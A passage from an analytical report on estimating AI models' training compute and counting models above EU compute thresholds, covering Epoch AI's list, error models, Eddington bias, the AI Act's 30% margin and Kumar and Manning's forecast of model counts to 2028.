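Epoch AI therefore does not impute compute for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and instead reasons from the models they were probably built on. It places the smaller versions, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, below 10^25 FLOP because of their size. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which relates models' benchmark errors to their training compute, leaves out reasoning models for a similar reason, the lack of data on how much compute they use while reasoning.

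Compute estimates also drift upward for newer models, even those that do not reason. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given score every year. A model released two years after the reference models would then appear to have used four times as much compute as it did. If it actually used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it would get the same estimate as Claude 3 Opus and go on the list.

Because of this drift, Epoch AI gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, released in February 2025, but the list still has an imputed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, released the same month. The drift argument implies that this figure is probably too high. However, Epoch AI's note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model, and Grok-3's estimate is seven times larger, which would make the GPT-4.5 figure much too low. GPT-4.5 is probably above 10^25 FLOP either way, but the imputed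 figure is a poor guide to its actual training compute.

Developers also differ in how much performance they get from the same compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A single curve for estimating compute from performance would therefore underestimate Grok 4's compute, overestimate that of the other two, or both.

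A newer method estimates model size from memorisation instead of ability tests. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how accurately a model can reproduce fragments of well-known texts, since larger models memorise more. It combines the results for many texts and fragment lengths into one index and converts it into a parameter count. In tests on models of known size, this gave reliable lower bounds.

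The compute formula needs the number of training tokens as well as the model's size, but a lower bound on size could still be enough to tell whether a model passes a threshold. A dense model with at least 400 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP by the time it has trained on about 4.2 trillion tokens, and Meta used almost four times that many for Llama 3.1 405B. For a mixture-of-experts model, the researcher would also need to know how many parameters the model uses for each token.

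### How many developers publish their compute?

In 2023, Epoch AI knew of 70 notable base models but had compute values for only 44 of them, or 63%. Some of those values were Epoch AI's own estimates, so developers had published figures for fewer than 44 of the models.

Epoch AI expects missing compute values to matter less over time. Since 2010, the number of notable base models has grown by 12% a year, while the number with a compute value has grown by 18%. If both trends continue, 61 of 88 models will have a compute value in 2025, and 140 of 155 will have one in 2030. The share without a value would fall from 37% in 2023 to about 10% in 2030.

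That would require researchers to learn the compute of a steadily larger share of models, and the recent evidence points the other way. Between March and late 2026, Epoch AI's whole database gained only about one compute value for every ten new models. (Some of the missing values may still arrive, since estimating takes time.)

The 2025 transparency index is the most detailed source on what companies publish. Wan and colleagues examined the flagship models of 13 companies. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute of the final training run, and neither company is on the list of 33. The researchers also compared their results with Epoch AI's estimates and found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute.

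Nine of the index's 100 questions are about compute, and the companies' scores on them differ enormously:

| Score on the compute questions | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | IBM, Writer |
| 44% | DeepSeek |
| 22% | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 11% | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0% | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

Researchers can sometimes estimate compute well even when a developer's score is low. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their flagship models, which reveals the number of parameters, and they also publish the amount of training data. Researchers can calculate the compute from these two numbers. Including IBM and Writer, five of the 13 companies have strong evidence available. For the other eight, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, researchers have to rely on weaker evidence.

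Some companies have stopped publishing figures they used to give. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its flagship model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The average transparency score fell from 58 to 41 out of 100, partly because the researchers made the questions stricter.

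Stanford HAI found that by 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the parameter count, amount of data or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. American developers had not directly reported their training compute in recent years either, so Stanford HAI could not fully confirm that American models still use more of it than Chinese ones. It adds that outsiders can estimate compute independently. But both standard formulas depend on details that these companies withhold, so researchers must rely mostly on test scores and hints about cost.

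The effect is visible in the list of 33, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models but none of the nine high-precision estimates. Those nine are for models from Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection and three Chinese companies.

### Three effects on the count

Any count that filters the database by compute leaves out models without a compute value, so the count is too low. Most of the 26 notable base models without a value in 2023 may have been small, but some were not. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues gave Claude 3 and Sora as examples of models without a compute value. About a year later, Claude 3 Opus and Sora were on the list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

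Compute estimates that fall on the wrong side of the threshold can make the count too high or too low. Opposite errors cancel out, so the total can be right even when some models are misclassified. Such a total is good enough for projecting a regulator's workload, but of little use for deciding which companies to contact. Researchers can allow for these errors by giving each model a probability of being above the threshold.

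Epoch AI also includes some models on judgement alone. Eight entries have no FLOP figure, four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora) and four from Google (Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3). They make up half of OpenAI's entries and two thirds of Google's, and without them the list would have 25 models. Because these entries have no estimates to compare with true values, a test like the one for benchmark imputation cannot measure how often the judgements are wrong.

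Epoch AI argues that GPT-4.1 belongs on the list of models above 10^25 FLOP because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by the time GPT-4.1 was released. Neither fact shows that the training run was large. OpenAI released GPT-5 later still, yet probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. GPT-4.1 may still belong on the list, since it would need only about a sixth of GPT-4.5's estimated compute to reach the threshold.

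Inflection reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead listed Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP, assuming that it used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 because it scored higher on a range of benchmarks. But better algorithms or data could also explain the higher scores, so Inflection-2.5 may well be below the 10^25 threshold.

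## How much can estimation error near the cutoff change a count?

An error in a model's compute estimate changes a threshold count only if it puts the model on the wrong side of the threshold. xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would still be above 10^25 FLOP even if the estimate were 40 times too high. The Chinese model GLM-4, at an estimated 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall below the threshold if its estimate were 25% too high.

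How much errors matter therefore depends on how many models lie near the threshold. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 FLOP, 25 have a FLOP estimate. Six of those are at or below 1.2 × 10^25, and nine are below 2 × 10^25. A simple stress test is to assume that every estimate is wrong by the same factor and count what is left:

| If every estimate is... | Models still above 10^25 FLOP |
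|---|---|
| correct | 25 |
| 30% too high | 19 |
| twice the true value | 16 |
| four times the true value | 6 |

Estimation error can also change the count at the lower threshold. The European Commission based the 10^23 figure on eight small models, and seven of them have estimates at or above it. If those estimates were all double the true values, only two of the models would actually reach the threshold.

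Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for one of 4 × 10^25 matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. They are right about a model well above or below the threshold. Such errors matter more for a count, because more than a third of the estimates on the list are within a factor of two of the threshold.

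### From an estimate to a probability

Errors in compute estimates multiply. Researchers get the chip count wrong by a factor of two, or the utilisation by a factor of 1.3, so being twice too high is about as likely as being twice too low. The usual model for this is a log-normal error, which means that the logarithm of the error factor follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The probability that a model is truly above the threshold is then:

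P(above) = Φ(ln(C/T) / σ)

C is the estimate and T is the threshold. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the error on the natural-log scale, so a larger σ means a less reliable estimate. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. It is 0.5 at x = 0 and about 0.98 at x = 2.

The formula needs a value for σ, and the evidence supports very different ones:

- **Benchmark scores: about 0.99.** When Epoch AI tested its estimates from benchmark scores, they were off by an average factor of 2.2, and ln 2.2 is 0.79. The average absolute error of a normal variable is about 0.8 standard deviations, which gives σ ≈ 0.99.
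- **Good documentation: about 0.3.** Erben and colleagues compared the two standard formulas on 23 models whose developers had published enough for both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the two formulas err independently and by similar amounts, σ is about 0.3 for each. Any error that both formulas share would not show up in this comparison.
- **The developer's own figure: about 0.16.** The European Commission expects providers' estimates to be accurate within 30%. It attaches no probability to that margin, but if it held nine times out of ten, σ would be about 0.16.

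The table shows the chance that a model is truly above the threshold, given its estimate:

| Estimate ÷ threshold | σ = 0.16 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8% | 23% | 41% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 87% | 73% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 91% | 66% |
| 2 | over 99% | 99% | 76% |
| 5 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

A model whose training compute is estimated at twice the threshold is almost certainly above it if the estimate is based on good documentation. If the estimate is based only on benchmark scores, about one in four such models would actually be below the threshold.

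The confidence grades in Epoch AI's database imply even larger errors, with 90% intervals that correspond to σ of about 0.67, 1.4 and 2.1. GPT-4's estimate has the lowest grade, so the formula gives the model only a 64% chance of being above 10^25. That seems too low for a model that many others on the list are compared with, and the grade may be too cautious.

### The expected count

The expected count is the sum of these probabilities over all the candidate models:

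E(N) = p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₙ

If the errors are independent, meaning that one estimate being too high reveals nothing about the others, the variance is also a simple sum:

Var(N) = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + ... + pₙ(1 − pₙ)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A model adds the most to the variance, 0.25, when its probability of being above the threshold is one half, and close to zero when it is almost certainly above or below the threshold.

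For the 25 listed models with estimates, σ = 0.99 gives an expected count of 19.6 and a standard deviation of 1.9:

| Estimate (× 10^25 FLOP) | Models | Expected number above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 1.6 to 1.8 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2.1 to 3.8 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 5.0 and over | 6 | 5.8 |
| Total | 25 | 19.6 |

This σ is too high for most of the list. It may also be a little high for benchmark estimates, because the average of 2.2 includes one large error (DeepSeek-V2, off by a factor of 4.6), and the spread of the seven test results is closer to σ = 0.8. Using 0.8 for every model raises the expected count to 20.4.

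Not all the estimates come from benchmarks, and Epoch AI labels nine of the 25 as high-precision. If σ is 0.3 for those nine and 0.99 for the rest, the expected count is 20.6, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The better evidence makes little difference because three of the nine (Inflection-2, Pangu Ultra and GLM-4) are so close to the threshold that even a small error could move them across it.

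### The models below the line

The expected count of about 20 so far covers only models with estimates at or above the threshold, so errors can only remove models from the count. A fair calculation also has to include models that may have been wrongly left out, so this figure does not show that Epoch AI has listed five models too many.

Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so a plain count of models above 10^25 would record it as zero. If researchers had estimated that figure from benchmark scores, they would have to give the model a 41% chance of being above the threshold, which would add 0.41 to the expected count.

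The sum should also include the 22 models that Epoch AI can't confidently rule out. An average probability of 25% would add 5.5 models, bringing the expected count back up to about 25. The table uses three different averages for these 22 models and a probability of 90% for each of the eight listed models without a FLOP figure. All of these probabilities are illustrative, since Epoch AI does not publish any.

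| Average probability for the 22 undecided models | Expected count for all 55 models |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29.0 |
| 25% | 32.3 |
| 40% | 35.6 |

Epoch AI's figure of 33 is within this range, so models wrongly included and models wrongly left out may roughly cancel. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 3.

Unconfirmed models matter more at the lower threshold, where they once outnumbered confirmed ones. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had 81 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP and 86 unconfirmed. If each unconfirmed model had an even chance of being above the threshold, they would add 43 to the count, with a standard deviation of less than 5. But the true average chance is unknown, which adds far more uncertainty than random variation does. The unconfirmed models would add about 22 if the average chance were 25%, and about 65 if it were 75%.

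### Shared errors

Independent errors partly cancel, because some estimates are too high and others too low. Shared errors push many estimates in the same direction at once. The variance then has an extra term:

Var(N) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(i, j)

The second sum includes every pair of models. The covariance Cov(i, j) is positive when two models tend to be misclassified in the same direction. Twenty-five models form 300 pairs, so even small covariances add up.

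In the extreme case, a single error factor applies to all 25 estimates. The expected count is still 19.6, because expected values add the same way whether or not the errors are linked, but the standard deviation rises from 1.9 to 6.8. The chance that ten or fewer of the 25 models are truly above the threshold is then about 11%. With independent errors, a count of ten would be about five standard deviations below the expected count and practically impossible.

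The real list is somewhere between these extremes, because models share errors in groups:

- **Benchmark curves.** Seven estimates come mainly from the same kind of fit. If it runs high by a factor of two, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro fall below the line. If it runs high by a factor of four, only GPT-4.5 stays above. In Epoch AI's own test, the estimates were too high by a typical factor of about 1.4, and correcting for that would leave all seven above the line.
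- **Utilisation.** If Epoch AI assumed 40% for developers that report no figure and the truth was 30%, every estimate made this way would be a third too high.
- **Number format.** An H100 chip can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If several developers moved to 8-bit training without announcing it, hardware estimates that assume 16 bits could all be too low by up to half.
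- **The parameter formula.** C = 6 × P × D leaves out some of the work of relating distant parts of a text to each other. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed one. The gap is only about 6%, but it makes the simple formula too low, and it grows as training texts get longer.
- **Links between estimates.** The figures for Inflection-2.5 and Claude 3 Opus both rest partly on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so an error in that estimate affects more than one model.

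Epoch AI estimated the training compute of three models just above the cutoff (GLM-4, Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain) from their parameters and data, so a wrong assumption about hardware utilisation or number format would not affect those estimates. A 30% error in every estimate at once is therefore unlikely, though it is still useful as a stress test.

### Why errors tend to inflate a count

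Even when errors are equally likely in both directions, they can make a count too high. Suppose 40 models truly used half the threshold and ten used twice the threshold, and one in five estimates in each group puts the model on the wrong side of the threshold. Researchers would wrongly include eight of the smaller models and miss two of the larger ones, so they would count 16 models instead of ten.

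Astronomers call this Eddington bias, after Arthur Eddington, who described it in 1913 for star counts. Faint stars are much more common than bright ones, so measurement errors move more faint stars into the bright group than bright stars out of it.

The size of the bias has a simple formula if the number of models follows a power law, meaning that the number above C falls in proportion to C^(−β). The larger β is, the faster models thin out as compute rises. Overestimating a model's compute by a factor e^ε has the same effect as lowering its threshold by that factor. Under the power law, this multiplies the count by e^(βε). Averaging over normally distributed errors gives:

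observed count ÷ true count = exp(β²σ² / 2)

For 2023, Kumar and Manning count 54 models above 10^23 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25. These give the following values:

| Range (FLOP) | Fall in the count | β | Inflation at σ = 0.3 | Inflation at σ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 54 to 19 | 0.45 | 1% | 11% |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 19 to 4 | 0.68 | 2% | 25% |

The bias is negligible for well-documented models. If all the estimates came from benchmarks, a true count of 20 above 10^25 would typically appear as 25. The bias grows quickly with σ because the formula squares it. At σ = 1.4, the value for the middle grade in Epoch AI's database, estimation error would inflate the count in the upper range by 57%.

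The same reasoning lowers the probability for each model. The earlier formula treats the truth as equally likely to be above or below the estimate, but if smaller models are more common, it is more likely to be below. With a power law, the corrected formula is:

P(above) = Φ(ln(C/T)/σ − βσ)

With β = 0.68 and σ = 0.99, a model estimated at exactly the threshold has a 25% chance of being above it, down from 50%. The expected number of the 25 listed models that are above the threshold falls from 19.6 to about 15. Correcting the count of 25 for the 25% inflation gives a true total of about 20 (25 / 1.25), so about five models with estimates below the threshold should actually be above it. This is a pessimistic case because it applies the error of benchmark estimates to every model.

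Under a power law, if every estimate is too high by a factor of m, correcting them all multiplies the count by m^(−β). For β = 0.68 and m = 2, a count of 25 models falls to 62% of its original value, or 15.6, compared with 16 in the stress test's direct count.

The agreement is partly luck, because real counts follow a power law only roughly. It fails in several places:

- **At the top.** No model is larger than the largest training run, so the count eventually drops to zero, which a power law never does. The drop is already visible on Epoch AI's list. Doubling the cutoff from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 removes 36% of the models with estimates, and doubling it again removes 63% of the rest. A true power law would remove the same share each time.
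- **Far below the frontier.** Databases miss many smaller models, so the recorded counts rise too slowly towards low compute. The true β near 10^23 FLOP is probably higher than 0.45, which would make the bias there larger than 11%.
- **From year to year.** Epoch AI found that the shape of the compute distribution varies enough between years to change projected counts by up to a factor of two.
- **In small samples.** The upper value of β depends on just four models. With six instead of four, it would be 0.50.

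The formula also assumes the same σ for every model. *Influence of a generalized Eddington bias on galaxy counts* (2004) uses numerical experiments with different error laws to examine the equivalent problem in astronomy, where measurements may get less accurate for fainter objects. For AI models, estimates are often less accurate for larger models, since the developers of the largest models disclose the least. A simulation that gives each model its own σ would be more reliable than a single correction factor.

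### "At least" or "greater than"

The count also depends on whether it includes models exactly at the threshold. Epoch AI's list covers models trained with "at least" 10^25 FLOP, while the AI Act's presumption applies only to models trained with more than 10^25. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes both EU thresholds as amounts that training compute must exceed.

Two models on the list, Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5, have estimates of exactly 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If those figures are taken literally, the legal wording would exclude both, and the list would shrink from 33 to 31.

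Whether Inflection-2 counts as above the 10^25 FLOP threshold depends on rounding. The European Commission asks providers to report compute to two significant figures, so a reported 1.0 × 10^25 could stand for any value from 9.95 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25. A provider therefore has to compare the unrounded figure with the threshold.

Inflection-2.5 is on the list only because Epoch AI raised its figure from 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 40% of the estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 used more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only 19% above Epoch AI's estimate, then 40% of its compute would exceed 10^25 FLOP without any adjustment.

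An expected count is much less sensitive to such judgements. At σ = 0.99, Epoch AI's adjustment of the Inflection-2.5 estimate from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP raises the model's chance of being above the threshold from 43% to 50%. The adjustment adds one model to the plain count but only 0.07 to the expected count.

### The Commission's 30% margin

Providers know their own chip counts, training times and model sizes, so they can estimate compute far more accurately than outsiders can. The European Commission lets them use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. It allows this margin partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training ends. Providers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

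Even with this accuracy, a model reported at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. At the low end, the true compute could be just over 10^25, since 7.7 × 1.3 is about 10. All six of the listed models at or below 1.2 × 10^25 are in this range, so which side they are on could still be in doubt even if their developers had reported the same figures as Epoch AI.

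A provider whose best estimate is above 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission, even if the margin of error means the true value could be below the threshold. A provider whose estimate is just below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute during and after training in case the total crosses it.

The choice of method can still determine whether a model is counted. Suppose the hardware formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the parameter formula gives 8.5 × 10^24, and the true value is about 10^25. Both estimates are within the margin, but only the first puts the model above the 10^25 threshold.

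Erben and colleagues would have providers report both estimates and compare their average with the threshold. They recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the product) in the main text of their study and the harmonic mean in the annex. The harmonic mean is always lower when the estimates differ. In this example, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.95 × 10^24, just below it. The Commission's guidelines do not require either mean.

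### Do developers stop just below a threshold?

A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to end training slightly early, but there appears to be no documented case of a developer stopping a run just below a compute threshold to avoid regulation. Epoch AI acknowledges that its projection leaves out this incentive.

Some models landed a little below 10^25 FLOP, including Meta's Movie Gen and the Chinese model Yi-Lightning. This isn't evidence that developers avoided the threshold, since some models will fall just short of any cutoff. Meta also trained Llama 3.1 405B with almost four times the threshold compute, so it was evidently willing to exceed it.

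If many developers were avoiding the threshold, models should cluster just below it and leave a gap just above it. Epoch AI's list has no such gap. Six models have estimates from 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and only three have estimates from 1.2 to 2 × 10^25. One of the six is Mistral Large, whose developer is based in the EU.

This test is weak because the list ends in May 2025, and developers had less reason to avoid the threshold before the EU duties started to apply in August 2025. Estimates that are off by a factor of two would also hide a narrow gap. A better test would use developers' own figures for models released since August 2025, both above and below the threshold.

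Developers also have easier ways to keep a reported figure below the threshold than stopping training early. A provider whose true figure was 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.3 × 10^24 and still be within the 30% margin, although deliberately choosing a low figure would break the requirement to use its best judgement. It could also move work into categories that the Commission does not count, such as training a large "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate (distillation). Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of training compute gives developers an incentive to design around it.

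Outsiders would struggle to catch a small understatement. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold mismatch between a provider's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. A provider that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 2 × 10^25 would be well inside that limit, with an error about as large as that of a typical benchmark estimate.

### How to report a count

Since so many models are close to the line, a single number such as "33 models above 10^25 FLOP" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. A better report would separate the models by the strength of the evidence. For Epoch AI's list, it could look like this:

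| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Date of the newest entries | May 2025 |
| Listed at 10^25 FLOP or more | 33 |
| Listed above 10^25 FLOP, strictly | 31 |
| With a FLOP estimate | 25 |
| With an estimate above 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 16 |
| Listed on judgement, without an estimate | 8 |
| Undecided, believed to be below | 22 |
| Expected count, all 55 models | about 29 to 36 |

The expected count should be published with the σ used for each kind of evidence and the probabilities given to models without estimates. Researchers should not assume that errors are independent when calculating its standard deviation, because that would make the count look more certain than it is. A simple alternative is to repeat the count twice, once with all estimates halved and once with all estimates doubled. For the doubled count, researchers would also have to publish their estimates for models below the threshold.

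In the example with σ = 0.99, the nine models with estimates below 2 × 10^25 FLOP account for 60% of the variance in the count. Reliable figures for those nine would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better estimates for the other 16.

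## How does the Kumar and Manning forecast to 2028 work?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many AI models will exceed training compute thresholds by the end of 2028. Its median forecast, published in April 2025, is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Iyngkarran Kumar is at the University of Edinburgh, and Sam Manning is at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

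Kumar and Manning project how much compute will go into training and work out how many models that compute would produce, rather than extending past counts along a trend line. They expect total compute to limit the number of large models, and they consider total compute fairly simple to forecast. They also doubt that any standard statistical distribution fits the spread of model sizes in past years.

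The calculation for each year has five steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI.
2. Take the share of it that goes to training released models.
3. Set the size of the year's largest model.
4. Divide the training compute among size bands, each covering one order of magnitude.
5. Draw random models from each band until they use up its compute, then count the models above the threshold.

Several inputs are random, so repeated runs give a range of counts. Kumar and Manning take the median and the 90% interval of these counts.

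The forecast's inputs come mostly from Epoch AI's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning use the 296 models from 2017 to 2023 that have compute estimates. They start in 2017 because that is when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's largest models. They leave out 2024 because the database was still missing many of that year's models, especially small ones.

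### Total compute and the training share

Kumar and Manning combine two growth rates for total AI compute. The training compute of the notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. The other rate, 3.4-fold a year, is from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress. They give Dean's figure three times as much weight:

0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

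Kumar and Manning describe this weighting as subjective. To allow for uncertainty, they add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so nine in ten draws fall between about 3.3 and 4.9.

Kumar and Manning apply 3.4-fold annual growth to everyone's compute, but Dean's figures give that rate only for the leading AI company. Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of that stock to grow 1.5-fold, which together make 3.4. Kumar and Manning read the 1.5 as growth in the share of the world's stock that is in use for AI. With 2.25 in place of 3.4, their weighted average would be about 3.3 instead of 4.1.

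More recent data also suggest slower growth. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock of computing power eventually grows at that rate too.

For the second step, Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of AI compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to answering users' requests, research experiments and other work. They slightly adjusted these shares from Dean's, which again describe only the leading company. Dean calls that part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast".

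The 40% may be too high. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Research and development compute excludes the compute used to serve customers, so final runs must have been an even smaller share of OpenAI's total compute.

### How compute divides among model sizes

The fourth step uses a pattern that Kumar and Manning found in every year from 2017 to 2023:

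A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute divided by that of the year's largest model, and A(m) is the fraction of the year's total training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller. The largest model has m = 1, so A(1) includes every model and must equal 1.

The exponent k is the allocation gradient. Moving up one order of magnitude in model size multiplies the compute for that band by 10^k. The historical values are spread fairly evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, so the simulation picks k at random from that range. The top band, which holds models within a factor of ten of the largest, gets 1 − 10^(−k) of the compute:

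| Size relative to the largest model | k = 0.9 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 10 | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 times smaller | 11% | 9% | 7.3% |
| 100 to 1,000 times smaller | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.58% |

In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and all the notable models together used 1.35 × 10^26. The top band took 90% of that and the next band 8.6%, which corresponds to a k of about 1.02. (For the smaller bands, the paper prints percentages that are a hundred times too low. The third band used 1.36 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1% of the total, not 0.010%.)

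When k = 1, every band contains the same number of models, because each band gets a tenth as much compute as the band above it and each of its models takes a tenth as much compute to train. At k = 0.9, each band has about 26% more models than the one above it, and at k = 1.1 about 21% fewer.

### The largest-model share

The number of models in each band depends on the largest-model share, the fraction of a year's training compute that goes to that year's largest model. A share of 0.5 allows at most two models of that size, and a share of 0.05 allows up to 20.

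Kumar and Manning illustrate this with an imaginary year in which 10^30 FLOP goes to training and k is 1. The table shows the top band:

| | Share = 0.05 | Share = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model (FLOP) | 5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^29 |
| Smallest model in the band (FLOP) | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Average size (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^29 |
| Compute for the band (FLOP) | 9 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^29 |
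| Number of models | 56 | 5.6 |

The average model size in each band is the geometric mean of the band's two limits. The number of models is the band's compute divided by this average, and the paper rounds 5.6 down to 5. The paper's tables misprint the averages as 1.6 × 10^27 and 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, which are ten times too small and would give about 560 and 56 models. The paper's counts of 56 and 5 are based on the correct averages, so the misprint does not affect them.

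The geometric mean is itself only an approximation. When k = 1, there is an exact formula. Call the year's training compute C and the largest-model share s, so that the largest model uses s × C. A thin slice of sizes from m to m + dm gets C × dm of the compute, and each model in it costs m × s × C. The slice therefore holds dm / (s × m) models. Adding up the slices across one order of magnitude gives:

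models per order of magnitude = ln(10) / s ≈ 2.3 / s

This gives 46 models for a share of 0.05 and 4.6 for a share of 0.5, slightly fewer than the paper's approximation. Total compute no longer appears in the formula, so more compute makes the models larger but does not change how many there are in each band.

In the historical data, GPT-3 used 46% of the training compute in 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022. Kumar and Manning exclude 2018 as an outlier, since a single image-recognition model used 78% that year. The shares in the other years are spread fairly evenly between 10% and 50%. Kumar and Manning extend the range down to 5% because low shares strongly affect the count.

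For 2025 to 2028 they keep this range but draw from a log-normal distribution, which makes low shares more likely. They do this because they expect more developers to train models at the largest scales, as xAI, Inflection and Mistral had begun to do.

### How many models does it forecast?

These are the forecast totals, which include models from earlier years:

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
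|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The figures are medians, with 90% intervals for 2028 in brackets.

A much simpler calculation comes close to these medians. It has no random variation, and it fixes k at 1 and the largest-model share at 0.15, which gives about 15 models per order of magnitude. Training compute starts at the 2023 total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP and grows about 4.1-fold a year, with a one-off cut of a quarter in 2027, when the training share falls from 40% to 30%. The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP is then 15 times the number of orders of magnitude between the threshold and the largest model:

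| Year | Largest model (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above 10^25 | New models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 1.5 | 24 | 47 |
| 2026 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 2.2 | 33 | 80 |
| 2027 | 4.4 × 10^27 | 2.6 | 41 | 120 |
| 2028 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 3.3 | 50 | 170 |

The totals include about 23 models from before 2025, which is the paper's median count for the end of 2024. For 2024, Kumar and Manning set the largest model to GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, instead of drawing a share at random.

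Kumar and Manning write in a later workshop version of the paper that the total grows faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially. The table also shows why. A 4.1-fold increase is about 0.6 orders of magnitude, so with 15 models in each order of magnitude, every year brings about nine more new models than the year before. Because this yearly increase is roughly constant, the total grows roughly with the square of time.

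The published medians follow this pattern. They imply 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 32 in 2026. Above 10^26 FLOP, they imply 7 new models in 2025 and 17 in 2026, so the yearly count rises by 10 at both thresholds. Percentage growth slows, with the total above 10^25 FLOP rising by 71% in 2026 and then by an average of 46% a year in 2027 and 2028.

The largest-model share probably accounts for most of the width of the intervals. In the simple calculation, using a share of 0.5 in every year from 2025 gives a total of about 77 models for 2028, while using 0.05 gives about 377. The total increases only about fivefold when the share falls tenfold, partly because a smaller share also makes the largest model smaller, which leaves fewer orders of magnitude between the threshold and that model.

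Errors in total compute matter less, because the number of new models depends on the logarithm of compute. Doubling the training compute in one year adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about five models.

### Counting models near the largest run

Kumar and Manning also forecast the count for a relative threshold, which rises as training runs grow. They count the new models each year whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

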